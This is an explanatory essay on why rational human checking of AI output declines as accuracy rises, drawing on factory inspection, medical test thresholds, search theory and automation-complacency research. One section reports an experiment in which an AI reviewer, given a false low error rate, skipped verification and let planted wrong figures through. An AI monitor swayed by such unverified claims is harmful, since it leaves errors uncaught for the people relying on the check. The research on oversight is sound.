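# Why rational human checking declines as AI accuracy rises

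## The basic argument and its origins

People who use AI systems often check the output before they rely on it. For example, a lawyer looks up the cases cited in a drafted brief, and a programmer reads generated code before merging it. Checking is one of the main safeguards against AI errors, but it takes time and money. A short calculation from decision theory implies that a sensible person will stop checking once the AI is accurate enough, even if each error would do as much damage as before. The remaining errors are then rare, but nobody is looking for them. Quality engineers worked out most of this reasoning for factory parts before it was applied to AI, and doctors have a version of it for deciding whether a test is worth ordering.

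### The gain from one check

Suppose an AI system has prepared a single payment for a clerk to send. She can release it as it stands or compare it with the invoice first.

The error rate, p, is the probability that the payment is wrong before anyone checks it. The loss per error, L, is the loss she avoids by catching an error, minus the cost of repairing it. The cost of a check, c, is the time, money or attention that the comparison takes. People sometimes miss errors, and the detection rate, d, is the probability that a check finds an error when there is one.

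Checking costs c every time. It saves L only if the payment is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability p·d. The expected gain from a check is therefore

p·d·L − c

and it reaches zero at the break-even error rate

p* = c / (d·L).

Below p*, checking costs more on average than it saves. Suppose the comparison takes $5 of the clerk's time, a wrong payment costs $10,000, and she spots four out of five wrong payments, so d = 0.8.

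| Error rate (p) | Expected loss avoided (p·d·L) | Gain from a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | $395 |
| 1% | $80 | $75 |
| 0.1% | $8 | $3 |
| 0.01% | $0.80 | −$4.20 |

Checking breaks even at an error rate of $5/$8,000, which is 0.0625%, or one wrong payment in 1,600. The margin is thin well before the error rate falls that low. At 0.1%, the clerk gains an average of $3 from each $5 check, and she would lose money if the comparison took twice as long as she thought.

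The last row is easier to believe when applied to a batch of payments. At an error rate of 0.01%, the person checking 10,000 payments should expect one to be wrong. Checking them all costs $50,000 and saves $8,000 on average. If she checks none, the firm loses $10,000 to the one bad payment but is still $42,000 better off than if she had checked them all. She knows the error rate exactly and skips the checks to minimize total cost, not because she is lazy or trusts the system more than it deserves. This differs from automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less than its actual reliability and the stakes justify.

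So far a check can only help or do nothing. Real checkers also make false corrections: they change or reject an output that was right. Let f be the probability that a check does this to a correct output, and K the cost when it happens. The gain becomes p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·K − c, and the break-even rate becomes

p* = (c + f·K) / (d·L + f·K).

With f = 1% and K = $200, p* rises from 0.0625% to about 0.0875%, or roughly 1 in 1,140. The expected cost of false corrections hardly changes as the AI improves, because nearly every output is already correct. In the batch of 10,000 payments with one error, this clerk would wrongly "correct" about a hundred good ones. Even if her time were free, checking would cost more than it saved once the error rate fell below about 0.025%.

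### Why unchanged stakes do not answer the argument

The argument already assumes that the stakes stay the same. A wrong payment costs $10,000 whether the system errs once in twenty payments or once in ten thousand, so L is the same in every row of the table. As accuracy rises, any given check becomes less likely to prevent that loss.

Higher stakes lower the break-even error rate. If a wrong payment cost $1 million, break-even would fall to 1 in 160,000, and the clerk should keep checking a system that errs once in 10,000 times. But for any finite L, some error rate is low enough that checking is not worthwhile. If p fell tenfold, L would have to rise tenfold to keep a check equally worthwhile, since d has little room to grow. Constant stakes are a premise of the argument, so pointing to them cannot refute it.

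*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a preprint about AI in knowledge work, contains a fuller version of the reply. The US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical oversight at drug companies, bar rules require an attorney's certification at law firms, and a surgeon who follows an AI's treatment plan stays liable if it harms the patient, whatever the system's average accuracy. These are good reasons to expect checking to continue, but they don't show that the gain from checking stays positive at every error rate. Liability adds to L, which lowers the threshold without removing it. A legal requirement makes someone check regardless of the gain. The preprint says that a radiologist can accept a 1% error rate on common cases. It concludes that "accuracy improvements shift the boundary but do not eliminate it," which is consistent with the argument, because the argument requires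 only a boundary that AI systems can cross.

### What the conclusion depends on

The arithmetic is hard to fault. The premises are easier to question, and there are several of them.

- L stays fixed while p falls. If people respond to better systems by handing over bigger jobs, L may grow as fast as p shrinks.
- c and d stay fixed too. If the errors that remain are the subtle ones, d falls, and this makes checking less worthwhile: at d = 0.4 the clerk should stop at 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,600.
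- The checker knows p. In practice somebody has to estimate it, mostly from past checks, and a firm that has stopped checking collects no new evidence.
- The AI errs equally often whether or not anyone checks.
- The outputs look alike to the checker. If payments to new suppliers go wrong more often, and the clerk can see which ones those are, the average error rate is the wrong number for her to use.
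- Expected value is the right standard. A firm that one bad payment could ruin has reason to pay more for a check than the check returns on average.

The example also treats the clerk and her employer as one party. If she makes the effort and the firm bears the loss, her break-even rate can be much higher than the firm's.

### Factory inspection

Engineers were using the break-even rate long before it was applied to AI. *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, a General Electric paper by Satterthwaite and Grad, calls it "breakeven quality". The paper is undated, but old enough that its instructions explain how to set a slide rule. Leaving overheads aside, breakeven quality is the cost per piece of inspecting a rejected lot, divided by the difference between the complaint cost of a defective piece and the cost of reworking it. Most defects never cause a complaint, so the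 complaint cost is the cost of a complaint multiplied by the chance that a defect will lead to one. Rework often costs more than this, in which case the difference is negative and inspection cannot pay for itself at any defect rate.

Two of their remarks apply directly to AI output. They wrote that inspection would be useless if every lot were of the same normal quality, because the factory would accept everything or reject everything, depending on whether that quality was good enough. Inspection is worthwhile when some lots may be worse than others and nobody can tell in advance which. They also conceded that some inspection makes sense even when their formulas don't justify it, because it pressures the supplier to improve future lots. Their formulas leave out that benefit, as does p·d·L − c, so the argument has to assume that checking does not affect future errors.

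The best-known version is the all-or-none rule of the American statistician W. Edwards Deming. In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) compared the average share of defective parts with the ratio k1/k2. Here k1 is the cost of inspecting one incoming part, and k2 is the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part. The factory should inspect every part if the defective share is above the ratio and none if it is below.

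Deming assumed a process in statistical control, meaning that defects vary only at random around a stable average. A sample from a delivery then carries no information about the rest of it, and each part has the same chance of being bad. If inspecting one part saves money on average, inspecting every part does too. The cheapest choice is therefore always to inspect all the parts or none. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter for quality managers from SPC for Excel, illustrates this with a card game. Clubs are defects, so the defect rate is 25%. If inspection costs $1 and repair costs $10, the break-even defect rate is 10% and players should inspect every card. If the costs are $2 and $5, the break-even rate is 40% and they should inspect none.

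One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer who tested every integrated circuit on arrival, though only one or two in 10,000 were bad. A test cost 30 cents and replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing every circuit would pay only if more than 1% were bad. Full inspection wasted 29.6 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with sixty circuits, nearly a tenth of the manufacturing cost. The engineer in charge argued that the tests were needed because the supplier lacked the equipment to do them, but Deming replied that the supplier seemed to be doing very well without it.

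A second example, from a New York bank, shows that Deming's rule omits d, the share of errors a reviewer finds. Reviewing a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500 on average, and at least one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. Break-even is 1 in 2,000, so Deming recommended checking everything. Yet he added that a reviewer may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best. With d = 0.5, break-even rises to 1 in 1,000, so at his minimum error rate checking everything saves nothing on average. If reviewers find two in three, it still saves money. Checking AI output is more like the bank's reviews than the electrical test of a circuit, so the formula should include d.

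Deming considered one kind of part at a time. He explicitly assumed that the plant tests every finished product before shipping it, that a bad part always makes the product fail that test and a good part never does, and that the supplier provides spares. The final test matters most for the comparison with AI, because it means that an uninspected bad part leads to a repair inside the factory, and the cost of that repair can be calculated. A legal brief or a payment file usually goes through no such test, and the first person to find an error in it may be a judge or a creditor. Deming thought his rule would also apply to repairs at the customer's premises if the costs were known. But he held that the business a company loses through a dissatisfied customer can be enormous and is impossible to estimate.

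He also warned against adopting "no inspection" without knowing the defect rate. The factory should still look at some deliveries and keep its charts. When inspecting everything and inspecting nothing cost about the same, he preferred to inspect everything because that builds up information fastest. For deliveries of highly unpredictable quality, he passed on a rule by Joyce Orsini that uses only the two costs. Under this rule, the factory inspects everything if k2 is at least 1,000 times k1 and nothing if it is less than ten times k1. In between, it inspects a sample of 200, then the rest if the sample contains any defects. The clerk's k2 is 2,000 times her k1, so if she had no idea how the AI's error rate might change from week to week, she would check every payment under Orsini's rule.

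Later writers on quality have mostly accepted the logic but doubted the inputs. In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology for a manufacturer, reviewed several factory cases. The factories had followed Deming's criterion, and full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. But the criterion depends on monitoring the process continuously with control charts and keeping out batches from periods when it had slipped. Deming had also hoped that factories would improve until their defect rates fell below the break-even rate and they could stop inspecting. In several of the cases this had not happened even after a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

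Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, found the formula "simple and logically unimpeachable", but noted that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because damage to the company's reputation dominates it. He was writing about suppliers with very low defect rates, such as one that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had three bad parts in the last million. An unchecked delivery from this supplier has a 99.6% probability of being free of defects. Testing a random 260 of the 1,000 parts raises that to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760 tests a day, although a defect arrives only about once a year. Baudin thought the sampling hardly worth doing. He considered a bad part strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and would then inspect everything until somebody had found the cause. This still requires noticing the bad part, for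 which he relied on gauges and mistake-proofing devices on the production line, which examine every part without adding labour.

### Medical tests and automatic monitors

The formula with false corrections has a separate history. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace its core to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 expressed the average profit from forecasting tornadoes as the gain from correct predictions minus the loss from false alarms. Medicine's version comes from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives a "testing" threshold, the probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat. Böttcher and Felder write this threshold as a fraction. The numerator is the cost and harm of the test plus the expected harm of treating a healthy patient by mistake.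 The denominator is that same expected harm plus the expected benefit of treating a patient whose disease the test has found. The fraction matches (c + f·K)/(d·L + f·K) term for term, with the error in place of the disease.

The medical version also has an upper threshold. If disease is likely enough, the doctor should treat without testing, because the result would not change the decision. Similarly, if an AI system is unreliable enough, the clerk should discard its work unread and prepare the payment herself. Checking is worthwhile only when the probability of error is between the two thresholds, and an AI system that keeps improving will eventually fall below the lower one.

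Research on automation applied the same quantities to a different question, whether a person or an automatic device should detect failures. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gave a criterion that compares the expected values of the two options, much as signal detection theory does. The criterion requires each candidate's probabilities of a miss and a false alarm, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

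A hypothetical case shows how much the choice between a human monitor and a device depends on that prior. A miss costs $10,000 and a false alarm costs $200. The human misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while the device misses 40% of failures but raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of normal cases. If 1% of cases are failures, the expected cost per case is about $22 with the human and $40 with the device. If 0.01% are failures, it is about $2.20 with the human, excluding wages, and $0.60 with the device. The device becomes cheaper when the failure rate falls below roughly 0.09%, because the human's better detection saves less money as failures become rarer, while the cost of her false alarms barely changes. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed decision criteria other than expected value.

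Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had reached a related conclusion without a formula in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She looked at process plants and flight decks, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch. Designers install the control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, she wrote that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Operators will not watch a display if the computer is very unlikely to fail. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

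These limits of attention would hold even if checking took no effort and the operator badly wanted to do it. They are separate from the clerk's reason for stopping, which would apply even if her attention never flagged, but the two can reinforce each other. Bainbridge also argued that the skills of control and diagnosis decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, called on just when something unusual has gone wrong. In the formula, d then falls along with p, so the break-even error rate rises as the actual error rate falls. Where someone must notice a rare event quickly, she wanted automatic alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and she suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She did not conclude that operators should stop watching. She argued from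 other people's studies and reported no experiment of her own, but p·d·L − c leaves out the effect she described if d is fixed.

Recent papers apply the calculation to generative AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a preprint on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, separates the effort of judging each output from the work of acting on accepted outputs. Rising accuracy reduces only the effort of judging, since the follow-up work grows with the number of accepted outputs regardless of their quality. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a threshold for AI drafts from a model in which the checker searches for a defect. If finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85%. That is 5/(600 − 10), again the time spent looking divided by the net loss from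 an error. The detection rate does not appear in the formula because Lijo's checker, unlike Deming's inspector, also chooses how long to look.

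## How much to check, and what gets through

The clerk checking payments could either compare a payment with its invoice or let it go. Many other checks can take more or less time. Someone reviewing a long brief can skim it for a minute or study it for an hour, and the detection rate d depends on how long she spends. As the AI improves, she can shorten her checks gradually instead of stopping all at once.

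### How long to look

Search theory, which the US Navy developed in the Second World War to hunt submarines, has a standard formula for the detection rate. Koopman (1957) openly published his work on how best to distribute search effort, a version of which had already appeared in a confidential report.

Suppose an output contains one error and the reviewer looks for it steadily, with no idea where it is. Her chance of finding it in the next moment is then the same however long she has already been looking. If she needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, her chance of finding it in any brief moment is the length of that moment divided by κ. The chance that she has missed it at every moment so far shrinks exponentially, and the detection rate after V minutes is

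d = 1 − exp(−V/κ).

With κ = 5 minutes, she finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. In each further five minutes, she finds 63% of the remaining errors.

Lijo, an independent researcher, used this law in a preprint of October 2026 to work out how long a person should spend checking an AI draft. The reviewer spends V minutes whether or not there is an error. With L also measured in minutes, an error that she fails to find costs her p·L·exp(−V/κ) on average. She wants the V that minimizes

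V + p·L·exp(−V/κ).

One more minute of looking costs a minute and reduces the expected loss by about (p·L/κ)·exp(−V/κ) minutes. That saving shrinks the longer she looks, and she should stop when it no longer covers the minute she spends. This happens when exp(−V/κ) = κ/(p·L), which gives

V = κ·ln(p/p*), where p* = κ/L.

If p is below p*, even the first moment of checking takes more time than it saves, so she should not check at all. This means p* is still the break-even error rate. It agrees with the single-check formula, c/(d·L), because a very short check of c minutes has a detection rate d of c/κ. Lijo acknowledges that the mathematics is Koopman's with only one place to search. Koopman's searcher looks only where the target is likely enough to be, and leaves the same chance of having missed it in each place searched.

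### Faster but no cleaner

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes and L is 590 minutes, which gives the break-even rate of about 0.85%. The last column of the table is the checking time plus 10 minutes for each repair and 600 minutes for each missed error.

| Error rate (p) | Checking time (minutes) | Outputs with an escaped error | Catch rate | Expected total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 92% | 18.3 |
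| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 83% | 14.4 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 58% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 15% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.6 |

The third column shows the share of outputs with an escaped error, meaning one that remains after any checking. This share is p·exp(−V/κ). Surprisingly, at the best V it equals p* whatever the initial value of p. The reviewer checks until the remaining chance of an error is 0.85%, and with a better AI she only starts closer to that point.

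Among 10,000 outputs with an error rate of 10%, there are 1,000 errors, of which she finds about 915 and misses 85. If a better AI lowers the error rate to 1%, the work goes faster, but she finds only 15 of the 100 errors and still misses 85. At 0.5%, she has stopped checking, so all 50 errors get through. The number of missed errors falls below 85 only when the error rate is low enough that she no longer checks.

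The catch rate, the share of all AI errors that she finds, is 1 − p*/p as long as she checks. As the AI's error rate falls, the catch rate falls slowly at first and then steeply. It drops by nine percentage points when the error rate halves from 10% to 5%, and by more than forty when the error rate halves from 2% to 1%. A manager who judged her by the catch rate would think her work had become much worse, even though she had applied the same stopping rule throughout.

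Each improvement in the AI still leaves her better off. As long as she checks, she loses an average of five minutes per output to escaped errors, while her checking time falls. This benefit doesn't depend on the exponential law. If she kept checking for as long as before, she would already lose less time when the AI improved, because fewer outputs would contain an error. She shortens the check only if that saves her even more. The falling catch rate is therefore not evidence that the better AI has done harm, provided that L and the difficulty of finding errors have stayed the same and that she bears all the losses herself.

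Each tenfold drop in the error rate cuts checking time by only κ·ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore saves as much checking time as going from 99% to 99.9%. For checking to be worthwhile at 99.9%, a missed error would have to cause the loss of more than 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours, of work. Greater accuracy alone doesn't change the rate of escaped errors until checking stops, but doubling L or halving κ would halve it.

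### Other ways of searching

The escape rate is constant because the curve is assumed to be exponential, but real checking may follow a different curve. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for some other uses, and extended Koopman's theory to cover those uses.

The assumption that the reviewer's chance of success per minute is constant can fail in two natural ways. If some errors are obvious and others subtle, she finds the obvious ones early and her chance drops. If she reads the output line by line without going back, her chance rises, because any error she has not yet found must be in the shrinking part she has not yet read. Lijo tried one curve of each type, using the Weibull distribution, which generalizes the exponential with a "shape" parameter. The chance of success falls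 over time if the shape is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With shapes of 0.5 and 2, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate did not stay constant.

The table shows the share of outputs that still contain an error after the reviewer has checked for the best length of time. It applies the example's costs to these curves, with a scale of 5 minutes, and to a perfect line-by-line reading, which takes 10 minutes and so finds an error after 5 minutes on average.

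| Detection curve | p = 10% | p = 2% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success falls (Weibull, shape 0.5) | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Constant chance (exponential) | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
| Chance of success rises (Weibull, shape 2) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Perfect line-by-line reading | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |

A better AI leads to fewer errors in the finished work when the chance of success falls over time, but it can lead to more when that chance rises. In line-by-line reading, for example, every minute before the end is worth the same, so the reviewer should read everything or nothing, as in Deming's rule for factory parts. While the error rate is above 10/590, or about 1.7%, she reads everything and catches every error. Just below that rate, she reads nothing, and nearly 1.7% of outputs go out wrong. She is still better off, because the ten minutes she saves matter more to her than the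 extra errors.

The catch rate never rises on any of these curves as the AI improves. Lijo proved that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who thinks errors are rarer has no reason to look for longer. The falling catch rate is therefore a more robust finding than the constant escape rate, which is a special case.

Research on factory inspection had already considered both kinds of search. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* derives a working speed that balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. Its sequel, *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995), does the same for inspectors who search in order, and treats random and systematic search as lower and upper bounds on real performance. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) asked ten students to inspect printed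 circuit boards for one or two faults, varying the share of defective boards and the costs. The students searched systematically. This is a reason to take the last two rows of the table seriously, but it doesn't settle which curve suits AI output, because a circuit board is easier to scan in order than an argument or a program.

Lijo's basic model also has the reviewer finish her planned V minutes even if she finds an error in the first minute. If she stops at the first error instead, the escape rate is not quite constant. It is 0.60% at an error rate of 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more errors get through as the AI improves. This happens because, when she has found no error, she now stops once the chance that one remains falls to 0.85%. At high error rates she has already repaired many of the outputs, and only the rest carry that risk. The model still assumes at most one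 important error per output, no false corrections and repairs that always work.

### When the worker and the institution have different stakes

Lijo's reviewer bears the consequences of her own mistakes, whereas *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a worker whose institution has more to lose than she does. She decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system, and how hard to check the result if she delegates. When she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

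In this model, a worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks she delegates. If she gains from delegating one task, she gains most from delegating them all, so she delegates everything or nothing. Tiny differences in ability can therefore produce very different behaviour. A worker who is slightly better at spotting errors than her colleague may delegate every task and check each one carefully, while the colleague does everything by hand.

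Huang and colleagues also describe the transition between checked and unchecked delegation as sharp, but in their basic model it is gradual. Effort in that model has diminishing returns, as on the exponential curve, and rises smoothly from zero once checking becomes worthwhile. Effort jumps when the first bit of it is nearly useless or unusually burdensome, which they showed with a detection curve that starts out flat and a checking cost that climbs steeply at the start. For example, if a reviewer has to read a whole contract before she can judge a summary of it, a small improvement in the AI could take her from a thorough check to none.

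They also found that a better AI can leave the institution worse off. In their main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of her effort. A worker who spends 1 unit of effort on each task she does by hand, and cannot spot any AI errors, expects 0.75 × 14 − 1 = 9.5 units per task by hand and 0.65 × 14 = 9.1 from delegating, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating is worth 9.8 units and she delegates every task. She gains 0.3 units per task, but the success rate drops from 75% to 70% and the institution loses 1 unit per task.

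This requires the worker and the institution to have different stakes, because with the same stakes she would delegate only when it benefited both. The AI in the example is also less accurate than the worker it replaces, so the example is limited evidence about highly capable systems. But a very accurate AI can cause a similar loss when a check has a fixed size. Suppose the clerk from the payment example bears only a tenth of the $10,000 loss, which makes her break-even rate 0.625%. When the AI's error rate falls from 0.63% to 0.62%, she stops checking, and the firm's expected loss from escaped errors jumps from $12.60 to $62 per payment. The loss would not jump if she could reduce her checking gradually along the exponential curve.

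The paper is theoretical, though Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases. This fell to 39% when the clinician had the AI's predictions, and the AI by itself matched the experts in 37%. The model implies that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues presented the analysis as an illustration rather than a test. They excluded the few cases in which the clinician had overridden a correct AI reading, though a full account of checking would have to include these false corrections.

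### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo's formula predicts that a reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate will check faster and miss more errors. Suppose the AI errs 10% of the time but she believes it errs 1% of the time. She checks each output for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of outputs go out with an error instead of 0.85%. Counting both the time saved and the damage from the extra errors, she is 33.5 minutes worse off per output. If she instead believes the error rate is ten times its true value, she is only about 7 minutes worse off.

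Lijo tested parts of the theory in 540 sessions with AI agents. No people took part, and the only reviewer model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about human checkers. The reviewer received a brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, taken from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted one seeded error in some briefs, such as a number from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each escaped error wasted 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

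Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and measured the share of seeded errors caught. One lookup caught 32%, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. An exponential curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, but there were only 25 faulty drafts at each level. The exponential model also implies that no number of lookups guarantees finding an error, whereas nine lookups completed this search.

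In the next part, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as predicted, but in 96% of the 120 reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where a full check and no check cost nearly the same, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. From 10% upwards, it checked every line in all of them. The reviewer was apparently making the cost comparison that its instructions invited. At 2%, it wrote out that comparison in every review with at most one lookup.

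Lijo estimated that a single lookup would have been slightly better than checking everything or checking nothing at both 2% and 5%, so the all-or-nothing pattern was not quite optimal. It does resemble the best policy for a perfect line-by-line reading. At stated rates of 10% and above, full checks caught every error, and the experiment could not test whether escapes settle at a constant rate above zero. It also could not measure escapes at low error rates, which matter most for the argument, because the drafts at 2% contained no errors and those at 5% contained one.

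The clearest result came from giving the reviewer a false error rate. Of 40 drafts, 30% contained an error. When Lijo stated the true rate, the reviewer always made at least one lookup and no errors escaped. When Lijo put the rate at 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time estimates in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later damage. The false rate caused this harm, because skipping the full check was reasonable at a stated rate of 3%, which is below the 4.5% break-even rate.

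A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. With it, 17.5% of briefs still went out wrong, and in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the brief's wrong figure, it corrected the brief, so every error that got through came from a review that never reached such a line.

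These differences are large, but the study is small and covers only one task. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance but did not register them externally. The errors were planted, which can make them easier to find than natural ones. Lijo planned to check this against the natural mistakes of the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, but Haiku made none in 140 briefs. That record was good enough to justify skipping the review at the stated costs. In 20 further sessions, a reviewer that knew nothing about the drafter's record checked every line of every draft and found nothing to correct. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took more than three times as long.

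## Rational decline or complacency: what people do

In the experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo could tell why the reviewer skipped its checks, because the instructions fixed the costs and stated an error rate. Employers rarely know this much about a person. When the clerk lets a wrong payment through, the firm sees only the missed error. She may have sensibly decided not to check, trusted the system too much, lost concentration, or looked at the incorrect figure without noticing the mistake.

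### Four ways to miss the same error

Suppose the clerk knows that the AI errs once in 10,000 payments. A check then costs $4.20 more than it saves, so she skips it. This reduction in checking is justified, even when a bad payment goes out.

Now suppose she believes the error rate is 0.01% when it is really 1%. She still skips the check for the same reason, but each skipped check now costs the firm $75 on average. This is over-trust, because she calculates correctly from a wrong belief about the error rate.

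Loss of vigilance is different because she never decides to check less. She means to compare every payment with its invoice and does so carefully for the first half hour, but then her attention drifts. She may also miss an error while fully alert. People searching for something rare tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report it. After several hundred good payments, she may glance at an odd figure and let it pass.

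These causes call for different remedies, but counting missed errors can't distinguish them. Raising the stakes doesn't distinguish a justified reduction in checking from over-trust either, since a well-informed clerk and an over-trusting one should both check more when errors have worse consequences. Telling a clerk the true error rate does, because she will start checking only if she was over-trusting. A study that aims to tell the two apart therefore has to vary the error rate and the stakes, and establish what the checker believed.

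Accident investigators face the same difficulty. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper is the subject of Aerossurance's *Complacency*, recommended that they stop using the word "complacency" and ask instead whether the person failed to perceive the risk, or perceived it and accepted it. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch took up her suggestion in a report on track workers. In one near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back safely along a line open to trains, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. Everyone on the team called this complacency, but it was over-trust, because one safe walk is almost no evidence about the danger of the next.

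### Moray's objection

The experiment in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, made complacency a research topic. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They had to step in when the system missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed nearly all the failures, regardless of the system's reliability.

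In *Attention and complacency* (2000), the engineering psychologist Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that such results did not show complacency. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention between displays, so her best policy is to look at a reliable system only rarely. Suppose a fault shows for ten seconds and the best policy, given her other tasks, is to look every forty seconds. Even if she follows it perfectly, she will see only a quarter of the faults. Even a good operator should therefore be expected to miss failures. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki wrote that calling her complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the problem may lie in the system's design.

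Moray proposed instead to calculate how often an operator should look and compare that with how often she does. In a 2003 paper he reserved "complacent" for people who look less than the optimum, and called those who look more "sceptical" and those who get it right "eutectic". The definition of automation complacency used here sets the same standard, and the 1993 experiment does not meet it. Parasuraman and his colleagues varied the automation's reliability, but they did not vary the consequences of a missed failure or calculate how often participants should have looked. Participants performed very well when they had no competing tasks, but this fits a rational account at least as well as it fits complacency, because they then gave up nothing by looking at the gauges.

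Moray's method can also produce results that fit poorly with his premise. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the losses from how people divide their attention in a flight simulation of this kind. In the model, the best sampling strategy is the same whatever the reliability of the automation. When the model was fitted to earlier data, participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in a way that led to greater losses than the others. One explanation is that both levels of reliability were low. A system that is 87.5% reliable still misses one malfunction in eight, and if that is far above the break-even rate, the operator should watch it as closely as a worse one. The result provides little evidence about systems that fail once in 10,000 times.

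Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey replied to Moray in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They accepted that complacency has to mean monitoring below some standard, and added that the shortfall should visibly affect performance. They still thought complacency was real. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, it affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. They cited experiments by Manzey's own group as evidence that somebody had applied a proper standard.

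Those experiments used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automatic aid named the fault, and the participant could confirm the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings, usually two to four of them. Each fault therefore had a known standard for sufficient checking, and the computer recorded which readings each person opened. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed it in one of the earlier studies and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed. The tendency was stronger in people who had never seen the aid fail.

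This is better evidence than a count of missed failures, because it shows that people had not looked. But it measures them against a complete check, whereas Moray had asked for a comparison with the best one. Opening every reading takes time, and the participants had other tasks. Those in the first of the 2012 experiments received a flat €70 for taking part, so they lost little by a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail were wrong about p, but their belief agreed with everything they had seen, so it is not clear that they were being unreasonable.

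Manzey and colleagues also found that people made errors for reasons other than incomplete checking. Some opened the readings, saw that they contradicted the aid and explained the contradiction away. Others opened the readings but did not take them in. The effort of checking can't explain these errors, because the participants had already opened the readings. The experiments also showed that one failure of the aid affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did. If this holds for AI, a single conspicuous error could bring checking back for a while, even if it is weak evidence of the overall error rate.

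### Why an ideal checker misses more

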